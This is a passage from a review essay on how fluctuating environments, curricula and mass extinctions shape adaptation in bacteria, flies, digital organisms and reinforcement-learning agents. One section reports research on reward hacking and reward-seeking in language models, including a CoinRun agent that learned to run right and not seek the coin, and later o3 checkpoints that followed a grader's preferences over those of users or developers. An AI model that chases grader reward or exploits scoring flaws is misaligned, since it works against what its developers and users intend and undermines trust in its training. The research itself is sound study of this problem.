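*Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* followed 24 populations of *E. coli* as the temperature moved between 15 and 43 °C. In two regular regimes, the temperature changed whenever the bacteria reached a set density. In a third, it changed at random times. The regular regimes produced more generalists than the random one, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.054). Besides being more predictable, the regular regimes required bacteria to grow at the current temperature before it would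 change, whereas the random one only required them to survive until the next change.

Two populations from the slower regular regime appear to have adapted to the sequence of temperatures. At 15 °C, they grew at least as fast as their starting strain if they had just been at 43 °C, but more slowly than it if they had already been kept at 15 °C. One had lost *fabF*, a gene involved in the response to cold. A predictable cycle can therefore create a hidden dependence, much like the dependence on citrate in Lenski's experiment. Although these bacteria evolved in a changing environment, a shift to prolonged cold would harm them.

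The fruit flies in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* (Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues, 2025) experienced much faster changes. Over 11 generations, some populations lived at a constant 27 °C and others at temperatures that moved between 21 and 33 °C in three-hour steps. One group had the same daily cycle of steps throughout, while for another the researchers shuffled the order every week. Each fly lived through many changes, so a type that could tolerate only part of the range could not take over.

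To separate evolved changes from the direct effects of temperature on flies and their parents, the researchers raised some flies from every group at 27 °C for two generations before testing them. Flies from the regular cycle at first died sooner than the others, but after ten generations they lived longer. Flies from the shuffled regime, which had no stable pattern, laid about 25% fewer eggs than those from constant conditions and survived no better.

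Vinton and colleagues found no evidence that variable temperatures also changed the flies' phenotypic plasticity, although they had expected it might change. Survival and egg-laying responded to temperature in much the same way in every group. Eleven generations may have been too few, and there were only three populations per regime. The shuffled regime was also only partly unpredictable, because each week's sequence repeated daily until the next shuffle.

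### When fluctuation hinders adaptation

Most of these studies used a single pair of environments, so their results may not generalize to other environmental changes. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) simulated evolution in many pairs of environments. The fitness that populations reached and the way they became more evolvable both differed significantly between pairs.

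According to the University of Vermont, the study covered 105 variable environments and reran evolution hundreds of times. Change helped some populations find better solutions and hindered others. Petak uses fruit flies as an example. Alternating warm and cold seasons might help a population adapt to both, but a long rainy period might undo its adaptation to drought, forcing it to start again when the rain stopped. It would then cope with drought less well than a population that had experienced nothing else.

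A population's history also affected how fit it could become and how hard that fitness was to reach. *E. coli* showed something similar on a smaller scale. Before the temperature experiment, the researchers let two nearly identical strains adapt to the same food at 37 °C, and the strains acquired different mutations. During the experiment, mutations in the gene *rho* were common in descendants of one strain and absent in descendants of the other.

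Kumawat and colleagues' results therefore show that intermediate switching can favor a high mutation rate and a position near the boundary, but not that it will do so for every pair of environments. They studied one pair with strong built-in trade-offs, which made it valuable to stay close to the other kind of specialist. Selection might favor neither if generalists could succeed or if organisms could sense the current conditions.

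Fluctuation can also cause populations to lose useful traits. Lalejini and colleagues reported in 2021 that this happened to digital organisms without phenotypic plasticity. Such losses can occur when new mutants repeatedly take over a population, because harmful mutations can hitchhike with each one. Plastic organisms can respond to the same changes without a new mutant taking over, so harmful mutations have fewer chances to spread.

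## How varied training and curricula affect agents

Kumawat and colleagues' digital organisms kept high mutation rates when their environment switched at an intermediate speed. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, also found an advantage for intermediate rates of change in evolving neural networks. They measured how well the networks coped with new conditions without further evolution.

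### Balancing poles on a slope

Each network controlled a simulated cart carrying two hinged poles of different lengths, and had to keep both upright by pushing the cart along a track. The track's slope (up to 15 degrees), its friction, and the starting positions of the cart and poles changed from trial to trial. A trial ended after 1,000 steps, or sooner if a pole tipped too far or the cart reached the end of the track. The networks could sense the slope and friction, so they could evolve to respond to them, a form of phenotypic plasticity.

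Milano and colleagues evolved populations of 100 networks. In each generation, every network produced one mutated copy, and the 100 of the 200 with the highest average scores over a set of trials survived. They varied the number of trials in the set and how often a new random set replaced it. Every run had a budget of 50 million trials, which allowed about 20,000 generations with 25 trials per network but only 2,500 with 200.

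They then tested the evolved networks in 1,000 random conditions. The table gives the best average score, out of 1,000, across the mutation rates and selection strengths they tried. A dash means they gave no result.

| Trials per network | Same set throughout | New set every 100 generations | New set every generation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95.3 | – | 130.2 |
| 25 | – | 760.2 | 709.5 |
| 50 | 646.4 | 745.2 | 698.9 |
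| 200 | 658.7 | 678.6 | 617.2 |

Networks that evolved with a single unchanging trial most closely resembled a population from a stable environment, and they did very badly under other conditions. Evolution started from random networks, so they probably never gained the ability to handle those conditions, rather than losing it. Most of the improvement came from including more conditions in each evaluation. Even a fixed set of 200 trials raised the score to 658.7.

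Changing the set every 100 generations added about another 100 points. Changing it every generation added only half as much, and with 200 trials it was worse than never changing the set. Milano and colleagues found no significant difference between changing it every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations.

Populations that keep getting new environments might do better by luck, because they might eventually get an unusually helpful one. To test this, the researchers evolved copies of the same populations in 100 different environments, but none gave an exceptional boost. They favor the explanation that new conditions allow more mutations to spread, provided the conditions last long enough for selection to act. Lineages whose conditions changed every 100 generations changed more in both genes and behavior, and lineages that changed more tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.5. This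 doesn't prove that the extra change caused the higher scores.

### Drawing environments at random

In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to vary training is domain randomization. The researcher chooses which features of the environment vary and over what range, and the simulator draws new values at random, typically for each episode. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used this method to train a network to locate objects, using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters. They reasoned that if a simulator is varied enough, the network may handle the real world as one more variation.

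OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, released in 2019, has 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. Karl Cobbe and colleagues used it to measure how much variety agents need in training. The researchers trained agents on a limited number of levels and tested them on others from the same generator. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap.

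Drawing levels at random can waste a lot of training. If an agent already solves 90% of random levels and another 5% are impossible, it can learn from only one level in 20. A curriculum is meant to pick out those levels. Opponents that improve along with the agent, as in self-play, provide one kind of curriculum, but an algorithm can also choose the levels directly.

### Choosing environments by regret

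Unsupervised environment design treats the choice of levels as a game between the agent and a level designer. A designer rewarded whenever the agent fails would soon produce impossible levels. Many methods therefore reward it for the agent's regret, which Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, define as

regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, π\* is the best possible policy for that level, and U is the total reward a policy earns there, with later rewards counting for less. If the best possible reward is 1 and the agent earns 0.3, its regret is 0.7. An impossible level has a regret of zero because even the best policy earns nothing.

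In theory, this game ends with the agent's largest regret as small as possible across all the levels the designer can make. If the designer can make only mazes with fixed walls, this guarantee doesn't cover mazes with moving walls.

The best policy is usually unknown, so regret has to be estimated. PAIRED, introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), uses a second agent for this:

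1. A designer network creates a level.
2. The main agent, called the protagonist, and a second agent, the antagonist, both play it.
3. The antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's serves as the estimate of regret.
4. Training adjusts the designer and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The designer earns no reward for a level that neither agent can solve, or for one that both solve equally well. As the protagonist masters simple levels, the designer has to make harder ones. PAIRED's agents did better in challenging unfamiliar environments than agents trained with domain randomization or with a designer rewarded only for making them fail.

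Prioritized level replay (PLR) needs neither a designer network nor an antagonist:

1. Generate random levels, run the agent on them, and estimate its regret on each.
2. Store the levels with the highest estimates.
3. Train on stored levels, favoring those with high estimates and those not used for a long time.
4. Keep generating new levels and repeat.

ACCEL adds mutation to this procedure. It makes small random changes to levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and stores the altered levels if their estimated regret is also high. The levels therefore evolve, with estimated regret as their fitness.

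### Evolving environments together with agents

In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley had already let environments evolve in POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. It trained simulated two-legged walkers on terrain with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET keeps a collection of terrains, each paired with its own walker, and repeats three steps:

1. Mutate some of the terrains, and keep new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
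2. Train each walker on its own terrain.
3. Try walkers on one another's terrains, and replace a walker if another does better on its terrain.

Some of the resulting terrains were too hard for the same learning algorithm when it started from scratch or trained on a direct path of increasingly difficult terrains. Moving walkers between terrains helped because useful skills sometimes developed on unexpected ones. In one case, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on one knee. A descendant moved to terrain with stumps, where it learned to stand upright, then returned to flat ground and replaced the kneeling walker.

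POET trains a collection of walkers, each for its own terrain, rather than one generalist. Like the archive of gaits in Cully and colleagues' robot, the collection preserves behaviors that would lose if every walker competed on the same terrain.

DeepMind tried to train a single generalist agent in XLand, a 3D environment in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of the game. The company reported in 2021 that its final agents had trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind used population-based training and filtered out tasks unsuitable for the current agent. The agents earned at least some reward on nearly every generated test task that a person could do, including games they had never played. However, earning some reward is much easier than playing well, and each agent took about 200 billion training steps.

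### Do curricula beat random variation?

A curriculum must outperform random variation to justify its extra complexity, and Rutherford and colleagues found that several leading methods did not reliably outperform it. Their main test was JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots use distance sensors to reach a goal without hitting anything. When four robots shared a map, PLR and ACCEL did not outperform domain randomization.

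To find out why, Rutherford and colleagues took a trained single robot and collected 2,500 levels, evenly spread from ones it never solved to ones it always solved. They then compared its success rate on each level with two common estimates of regret:

- **Maximum Monte Carlo** takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned on the level and subtracts the reward it currently expects, averaged over the episode.
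- **Positive value loss** measures how much better things turn out than the agent expected, and counts the times when they turn out worse as zero.

Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better but still gave high scores to many levels that the robot had mastered. Both estimates rely on an agent's predictions of reward, which are poor when the agent can see little of its surroundings.

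This can reverse the ranking, so that the curriculum chooses a level the robot has already mastered over one it has always failed. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, failure earns 0, and later rewards count in full. On a level the robot always solves, its true regret is 0, but if it can't see the goal and predicts a reward of only 0.6, maximum Monte Carlo gives the level a score of 0.4. On a solvable level where it has always failed, its true regret is 1, but its highest reward so far is 0, so the score can't be above 0 unless the prediction is negative.

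Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by "learnability" instead, defined as

p × (1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This is 0.25 for a level it solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. The chance of success, p, reflects how often the agent gets a rewarding experience to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve.

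Sampling for Learnability periodically runs the agent on random levels and stores the most learnable ones. By default, it tests 5,000 levels, keeps 1,000, and draws half of each training batch from those. The other half is still random, so the method adds a curriculum to domain randomization.

They also devised a stricter test. They ran each trained agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and picked the levels where it did worst. They then ran it on those levels again, because some end up among the worst through bad luck.

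| Environment | Learnability method compared with domain randomization |
|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | About the same on average, better on the worst levels |
| JaxNav, four robots | Better on both random and hand-designed maps |
| Minigrid mazes | Similar on hand-designed mazes, better on the worst levels |
| XLand-Minigrid, a small grid version of XLand | Better on average and on the worst levels |

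A curriculum can beat random variation, but in two of the four environments it helped mainly on the hardest levels. Average success with one robot, reported alone, would have shown almost no benefit from any curriculum.

Only some of the comparisons used equal compute. Testing thousands of levels takes time, so Rutherford and colleagues gave their learnability method fewer training updates in two environments. This matched its running time to ACCEL's with one robot and to PLR's in XLand-Minigrid, but not to domain randomization's. With four robots, every method got the same number of updates, so the learnability method used extra compute to choose its levels. In Minigrid, the extra time was negligible.

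In the single-robot test, the researchers also tried a version that was given information about which levels were solvable and chose those where the robot failed most often, which is close to true regret. It performed about as well as the learnability method, so the results do not discredit regret itself. Without that information, the same rule did badly because it kept choosing impossible levels. Rutherford and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Michael Beukman and others showing that even exact regret can stay high on levels where the agent has nothing more to learn, which can stall training.

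The tested form of learnability applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the outcome. It also depends on generating and testing many levels with little compute. In a very large space of possible environments, random generation might rarely produce a usable level.

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses positive value loss, an older estimate of regret, to decide where an agent should train. Its method follows many sequences of environments at once, trains more often on those with high estimated regret, and drops those with low estimated regret. It also returns to earlier environments to reduce forgetting. If positive value loss often favors mastered levels, as it did in JaxNav, the method may spend some of its training on levels from which the agent can learn little.

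### New samples and new kinds of environment

Most of these tests use new environments of the same kind as the training environments. Milano and colleagues drew their test slopes from the same range as their training slopes, and Procgen's unseen levels come from the same generator as its training levels. High scores in such tests show that an agent has not just memorized its training environments, but not that it could cope with a slope steeper than any in training or a game with different rules.

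Some tests differ more from the training conditions. Rutherford and colleagues trained robots in groups of four, but their hand-designed test maps included groups of one, two and ten. Moving from simulated images to real ones is an even larger change. In the Overcooked experiments described earlier, training in varied kitchens helped agents cooperate with new partners, so variety in one feature can sometimes prepare agents for a change in another.

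Varied training does not help if the feature that later changes stays fixed during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The agent was trained on CoinRun, one of the 16 Procgen games, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

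A little variation in the feature that distinguishes two behaviors can matter more than a lot of variation in other features. If a game's coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward, and adding another 10,000 layouts with the coin in that position will not change this. Suppose instead that the coin is somewhere else in 5% of levels, and an agent that runs right misses it in half of those. Running right then earns 2.5% less than seeking the coin, so the reward favors the intended behavior.

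After the change, the agent in this example can still avoid obstacles and run to the end of the level, but it uses that skill for something its designers did not want. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated how such unintended goals depend on what an agent learned before. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 environments outside their training, and found that features that stand out strongly influenced these goals.

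### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

Language models now train on many kinds of task, and working out what the grader will reward and doing that succeeds on nearly all of them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes such reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model might seek reward without hacking if it sees that it could cheat on a programming test, reasons that the grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem honestly. Reward hacking can also occur without reward-seeking, as when a simple game-playing agent exploits a flaw in the scoring without having any concept of reward.

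Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

The basic idea of selection on traits comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose a fraction p of a model's attempts at a task have some trait. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of r₁, and those without it earn r₀. If training made each attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward, the trait's share would change by

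p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. This is a simple case of the Price equation. With p = 40%, r₁ = 0.7 and r₀ = 0.5, the trait's share rises to about 48% in one round. A trait that starts at 1% rises only to about 1.4%, and one that never appears can't spread at all.

The equation does not require the trait to cause the higher reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small artificial policy earned reward only for the hidden quality of its actions. A trait positively correlated with quality still became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer. This resembles genetic hitchhiking in Lenski's bacteria.

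When the training budget is fixed, variety favors strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one environment, provided that practice in one environment also helps in others. Suppose a model makes one million training attempts. It can practice a separate trick for each environment 100,000 times if there are ten environments, but only 100 times if there are 10,000. In both cases, it can practice a strategy that works everywhere in all one million attempts.

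*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, examines this condition with a toy model. A model in training can either reason about reward or use a skill specific to the environment, and both can eventually earn full reward. The approach it uses more often improves faster, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the specific skill does not improve too fast. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster. Adding environments strengthens the effect of transfer. In simulations that assumed reward-seeking was more effective on average and transferred at least as well as specific skills, it eventually dominated as the variety of environments increased. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took, and the relationship was roughly linear on a log-log plot. For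 example, if reward-seeking needed twice as many environments when it started ten times as rare, it would need eight times as many when it started 1,000 times as rare.

The toy model's assumptions may well be wrong. It treats specific skills and reward-seeking as entirely separate, but working out what a grader wants is of little use to a model that can't do the task. A reader of the post objected that if reward-seeking depends on specific skills, improving those skills directly might be more worthwhile. Another pointed out that drives specific to one context may make the best strategies there easier to find. Arithmetic also transfers widely, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The pressure toward general strategies that makes varied training useful can therefore favor both abilities that designers want and unwanted motives.

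### Evidence from language models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking directly by training language models on synthetic documents. The documents stated that the grader preferred one kind of behavior and that someone else, such as the users or developers, preferred another. The researchers then checked whose preferences the model followed. They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more.

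The test also gave the expected result for a model deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. Apollo Research reports that the average shift toward the grader's preferences was 86% in that model and 33% in the original.

The increase may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find an increase. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why.

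These experiments compared amounts of reinforcement learning rather than variety of training, so neither result tests the prediction about varied training. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total compute, and then measure whose preferences each copy followed. *Physics of RL* proposes a related experiment that would make reward-seeking common enough to study in a small model, then check whether reward-seeking needs less of a head start to take over when the model trains on more environments.

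## What shocks do to the survivors

A shock such as a severe heatwave or a new antibiotic can kill most of a population, and every later generation then descends from the few survivors. Varied training, by contrast, lets agents practice under many conditions without killing any of them.

Shocks can select for a particular trait by sparing the individuals that have it. They also reduce the population's size, which removes other variation at random. The survivors may be generalists, specialists in resisting that one shock, or lucky.

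Suppose that in a population of 10,000, 100 individuals carry a variant that protects against heat and ten carry an unrelated variant that protects against drought. A heatwave kills everyone except the 100 with the heat variant. Because the two variants are unrelated, the heatwave kills drought-tolerant individuals at the same rate as everyone else, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them survives.

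### Beetles after a bottleneck

The experiment in *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* isolated the random part of this process. The researchers reduced 60 populations of red flour beetles to two individuals each. In the next generation, they let some populations grow to six beetles (an intermediate bottleneck) and kept the others at two (a strong one).

On average, a generation of N breeding individuals preserves 1 − 1/(2N) of a population's genetic variation, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. Two generations of two beetles should leave 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the variation, and a generation of two followed by one of six should leave about 69%. Using population sizes in every generation, the researchers estimated that 54% and 68% remained at the start of the main experiment.

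The populations had six generations to regrow. The researchers then took 100 beetles from each and moved them from wheat flour to a much poorer food made mostly of corn flour. They did the same with 100-beetle samples from a large population that had never had a bottleneck, and followed all the groups for six more generations. The last two columns of the table cover only populations that survived.

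| Earlier history | Populations | Died out | Lowest average size | Final offspring per adult |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bottleneck | 23 | 0% | 96 | 2.57 |
| Intermediate bottleneck | 23 | 21.7% | 65 | 1.70 |
| Strong bottleneck | 34 | 23.5% | 60 | 1.87 |

Every population started the test with the same number of beetles, so the extra extinctions came from the lasting genetic effects of the bottleneck. The experiment could not separate two likely causes. The bottlenecked populations had less variation for selection to act on, and they were more inbred, so more beetles inherited two copies of the same harmful variant.

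The strong bottleneck was not clearly worse than the intermediate one. Extreme inbreeding can expose harmful variants to selection and so remove some of them, which may have offset part of the damage. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest difference.

Populations that stay small can die out even without a shift. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, digital organisms evolved for 250,000 generations at fixed maximum population sizes. With a maximum of ten individuals, 47 of 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated until the organisms could no longer produce viable offspring. With a maximum of 20, one in 100 died out, and with 30 or more, none did.

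### Why empty niches can favor evolvability

Repeated extinctions can also improve the survivors. *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) simulated organisms on a grid of 401 × 401 niches, each representing a way of life. Each organism inherited only a niche and an evolvability, defined as the probability that its offspring would move to a neighboring niche. Each niche could support a limited number of organisms, and outsiders could not enter a full one.

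In Lehman and Miikkulainen's runs without extinctions, average evolvability rose for about 2,000 generations, until every niche was full, and then leveled off. When they periodically killed everything outside five randomly chosen niches, average evolvability kept rising, and it rose more when extinctions were more frequent.

The extinctions spared five niches at random, so they did not themselves favor evolvable organisms. A fast-spreading lineage that holds 80% of the niches before an extinction holds, on average, 80% of the spared ones. But it is almost certain to keep at least one, while a lineage with 20% has a one-in-three chance of losing all of its niches. The survivors then spread into a nearly empty grid, and the lineages that change niche most readily spread fastest. This spread stops when the grid is full, and each extinction starts it again.

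Lehman and Miikkulainen found the same effect in neural networks that controlled a wheeled robot in a maze or a two-legged walking robot. A robot's niche was the square of the floor where it ended up, and they estimated a network's evolvability by counting how many different squares 200 of its mutants reached. In both tasks, evolvability ended higher with extinctions than without. Populations also reoccupied more niches in the first ten generations after later extinctions than after earlier ones.

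Extinctions every 600 generations significantly improved the robots' results in both tasks, and populations without extinctions never did significantly better than those with them. The best walker from any run with extinctions traveled almost twice as far as the best from runs without.

The extinctions were much more frequent and severe than real ones, although milder extinctions also raised evolvability in the grid model, though by less. More importantly for sudden shifts, the maze and the floor never changed. The more evolvable networks produced more varied behavior, which might help in a new maze, but Lehman and Miikkulainen did not test that.

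### Competition within niches

In *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022) simulated niches with a changing climate. Each organism had a preferred climate, a range of climates it could tolerate, and a mutation rate, all of which could evolve. Doubling the range halved the organism's fitness in its preferred climate. They call this range plasticity, but it did not depend on environmental cues, so an organism with a wide range was closer to a generalist.

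The climate was constant, rose and fell in a regular cycle, or varied at random from one generation to the next. Parents were chosen by one of three rules. Under two of them, organisms competed only within their own niche, and the parents were either the fittest or chosen at random. Under the third, the whole population competed and the fittest reproduced. The table shows the results with many niches.

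| Climate | Competition within niches, fittest favored | Competition within niches, random parents | Population-wide competition, fittest favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Survived | Survived | Survived in a single niche |
| Regular cycle | Survived small swings, and larger ones if slow enough | Died out unless swings were very small and fast | Died out unless swings were very small and fast |
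| Moderate random variation | Survived | Survived | Died out early |

Population-wide competition produced similar specialists, so a climate that one could not tolerate threatened them all. Competition within niches protected organisms that were good enough for their own niche, even if others elsewhere were fitter, much as the archive of robot gaits protected slow but unusual ones. In larger cycles, the population also needed selection for the fittest organisms within each niche, because otherwise it adapted too slowly.

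Random variation killed populations with only one niche under conditions that populations with 100 niches could survive. In constant climates where most niches could support few organisms, organisms kept a wide tolerance if there were many niches and they competed only within each one. A stable environment therefore does not always eliminate generalists. However, mutation rates fell almost to zero in every constant climate. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier did not move these populations to a new climate, so the model does not show how the populations would have coped with one sudden shift.

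### When stress favors mutators

A shock can also change the survivors' mutation rate. Tuffaha and Wahl (2025), in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, modeled a population in worsening conditions where some individuals are mutators. To represent the cost of a high mutation rate, the model multiplies growth by

1 − ν/ν_c,

where ν is the number of mutations per genome per generation and ν_c is the rate at which growth stops.

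If ν_c is 1 and the normal mutation rate is 0.001, a mutator with 100 times that rate grows about 10% more slowly than the rest. If the normal rate is 0.01, the same 100-fold increase stops growth. This is why strong mutators are most useful in populations whose normal rate is low.

Because of this disadvantage, mutators in the model decline unless one of them acquires the mutation that rescues the population. That mutator's descendants then take over, inheriting its high mutation rate. Mutators in the model can therefore take over only under stress. In Lenski's bacteria, high mutation rates could spread without such stress because they could spread with ordinary beneficial mutations, which the model leaves out.

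New mutators sometimes do better when stress builds gradually than when it is sudden. A lineage must first become a mutator and then acquire the rescuing mutation, and a fast decline may leave too little time for both. When the normal mutation rate was low, new mutators were likely to take over only if conditions worsened very slowly. At intermediate mutation rates, the speed of change could make little difference.

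Mutators that are already present need only the second step. If 1% of cells mutate 100 times as fast as the others, they produce about half of all new mutations. Tuffaha and Wahl found that such mutators could be much more likely than normal cells to rescue the population, again if the normal mutation rate was fairly low.

A population rescued by mutators may adapt faster to a different shock, since it produces more mutations of every kind. But if conditions then stay the same for a long time, it may lose unused abilities quickly, as Lenski's mutators did.

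### Random culls and long famines

*Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms* (Yedid, 2007) compares the effects of filtering and random loss by subjecting communities in Avida to two kinds of extinction. The organisms formed a food web in which some used the only two resources the environment supplied and released by-products that others could use. The top level of the web depended on the hardest logic operation, EQU.

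Yedid evolved 100 communities of up to 3,600 organisms for 100,000 updates, a unit of time in which each organism runs about 30 instructions on average. He then ran each community forward in two ways. In one, he killed all but four randomly chosen organisms. In the other, he cut the supply of resources to a hundredth of its earlier level for 5,000 updates and then restored it. The table shows how many updates it took for the average activity at each level of the food web to return to its earlier value.

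| Level of the food web | After random cull | After famine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bottom | 7,650 | 28,450 |
| Second | 6,900 | 32,200 |
| Third | 19,950 | 85,150 |
| Top | 37,050 | More than 100,000 |

Recovery was much slower after the famine than after the random cull, even though the world was still nearly full of organisms when the famine ended. The famine favored organisms that copied themselves quickly and did little else. The average number of instructions needed to reproduce fell from 1,356 to 282. Of the 87 communities that could perform EQU before the famine, 79 lost the ability. After the random cull, EQU disappeared from 27 of the 100 communities.

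The famine survivors' crowded surroundings might have slowed their recovery. To test this, Yedid placed a few organisms from 50 of the communities in empty worlds. Organisms taken at the end of the famine still recovered more slowly than survivors of the random cull, so crowding was not the whole explanation.

He also tested the four fastest-reproducing organisms from each of these communities just before the famine. At the two lowest levels, these organisms at first recovered about as well as the random survivors, but then slowed until they matched the famine survivors. At the third level, their recovery was between those of the two groups. So some of the harm came from sorting existing organisms, and the rest probably came from further adaptation to the famine.

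Filtering therefore did more lasting damage than reducing a community to four individuals, but this doesn't show that random losses are usually less harmful. Avida organisms reproduce asexually, so they avoid the inbreeding that may have harmed the beetles, and their high mutation rate quickly creates new variation. The famine also lasted many generations, while the cull was instantaneous.

Whether the two groups differed also depended on how recovery was measured. After 1,000 updates, the number of coexisting types had recovered about equally in both. The groups differed when Yedid gave more weight to types higher in the food web, but by the end of the experiment they were similar on that measure too. Both remained below communities that had no extinction.

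Later work added milder extinctions. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions*, Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues (2012) traced the ancestry of the organisms in each community. They counted how many of the 100 communities had the same most recent common ancestor at the end as just before the extinction. A change in that ancestor means that one of the oldest branches of the family tree has died out.

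| Treatment | Communities with the same common ancestor |
|---|---:|
| No extinction | 89 |
| Random cull, 1% survive | 89 |
| Mild famine | 87 |
| Random cull, 0.1% survive | 48 |
| Severe famine | 20 |

Killing 99% of organisms at random had no detectable effect on this measure of lost ancestry, but killing 99.9% had a large effect. The severe famine did the most damage by this measure, but on most others, the severity of the extinction mattered more than whether it was random or selective. Some old branches survived the shock and then disappeared during the recovery.

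*Examining Community Stability in the Face of Mass Extinction* (Luo, Heier and colleagues, 2019) also found that severe famines changed communities most. Severe random culls generally had smaller effects, including a slight shift toward generalists. Luo and colleagues caution that relatively few of the undisturbed communities stayed stable on any of their measures throughout the experiment, so in most cases the extinctions did not disrupt a stable state.

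### Survivors in the fossil record

Fossils rarely show directly how broad a species' niche was, so paleontologists often study how widely it was distributed. In 1986, David Jablonski compared how well marine snails and bivalves survived ordinary times late in the Cretaceous period with how well they survived the mass extinction that ended it 66 million years ago. In ordinary times, having widespread species helped a group survive. That advantage disappeared in the mass extinction, but genera that were widespread as a whole still survived more often, whether or not their individual species were widespread.

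This suggests that the traits that protect species in ordinary times may not protect them from a rare catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about generalists, because a species can have a narrow niche and still be widespread if the conditions it needs are common.

Other fossil evidence resembles the results of Yedid's famine. He cites many reports, often anecdotal, that larger and more complex organisms were especially likely to die out in mass extinctions. Among foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, larger floating species disappeared at the end of the Cretaceous, while smaller, simpler ones survived.

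After a mass extinction, the complexity of floating foraminifera recovered before the number of species did, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Evolution imposes speed limit on recovery after mass extinctions* (2019). The researchers interpret this as a sign that survivors could not diversify fully just by refilling empty niches and first had to rebuild lost evolutionary innovations.

### When the next shock is different

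Heinen, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes*, argue that survivors of one extreme event might have an advantage if the same kind of event happens again, but that this advantage is "highly unlikely" to help against a different kind. They accept that protection can carry over when two stresses trigger the same biological response, as when adjusting to heat also helps an animal cope with low oxygen. Their review is mainly an argument, because they found few studies of repeated extreme events and none that followed the long-term evolutionary effects.

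Earlier experiments suggest that adapting to one shock can help in another, so "highly unlikely" is too strong as a general rule. For example, adapting to uranium gave worms some advantages in salt, though adapting to salt did not help them in uranium. The effect depends on whether the trait that the first shock favors also helps in the second.

The heat and drought example shows that timing matters too. In the table below, each carrier of the drought variant has a 10% chance of founding a lineage that survives a drought, and no new mutations arise. The table compares the original case, where the two kinds of tolerance are unrelated, with one where five of the ten drought-tolerant individuals also tolerate heat.

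| When the drought begins | Chance of rescue, unrelated traits | Chance of rescue, overlapping traits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any heatwave | 65% | 65% |
| Immediately after the heatwave | 1% | 41% |
| After regrowth to 10,000 | At most 10% | Nearly 100% |

When heat tolerance and drought tolerance overlap, the heatwave raises the share of drought-tolerant individuals from 0.1% to 5% but halves their number. The population is therefore more vulnerable to drought until it regrows, and better prepared afterwards. When the two traits are unrelated, the population can regrow but usually doesn't regain the lost variant, which must come from a new mutation or from migrants.

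In the wild, a second shock may come before the survivors have recovered. Heinen and colleagues note that sublethal heat can sharply reduce fertility, so even individuals with the right trait may take time to rebuild the population. Earlier exposure can also protect an individual without any selection. Corals on the Great Barrier Reef bleached less in a 2017 heatwave than in a weaker one the year before, and researchers attributed this to a lasting response to the first heatwave. Such a response may help the survivors without better preparing their descendants.
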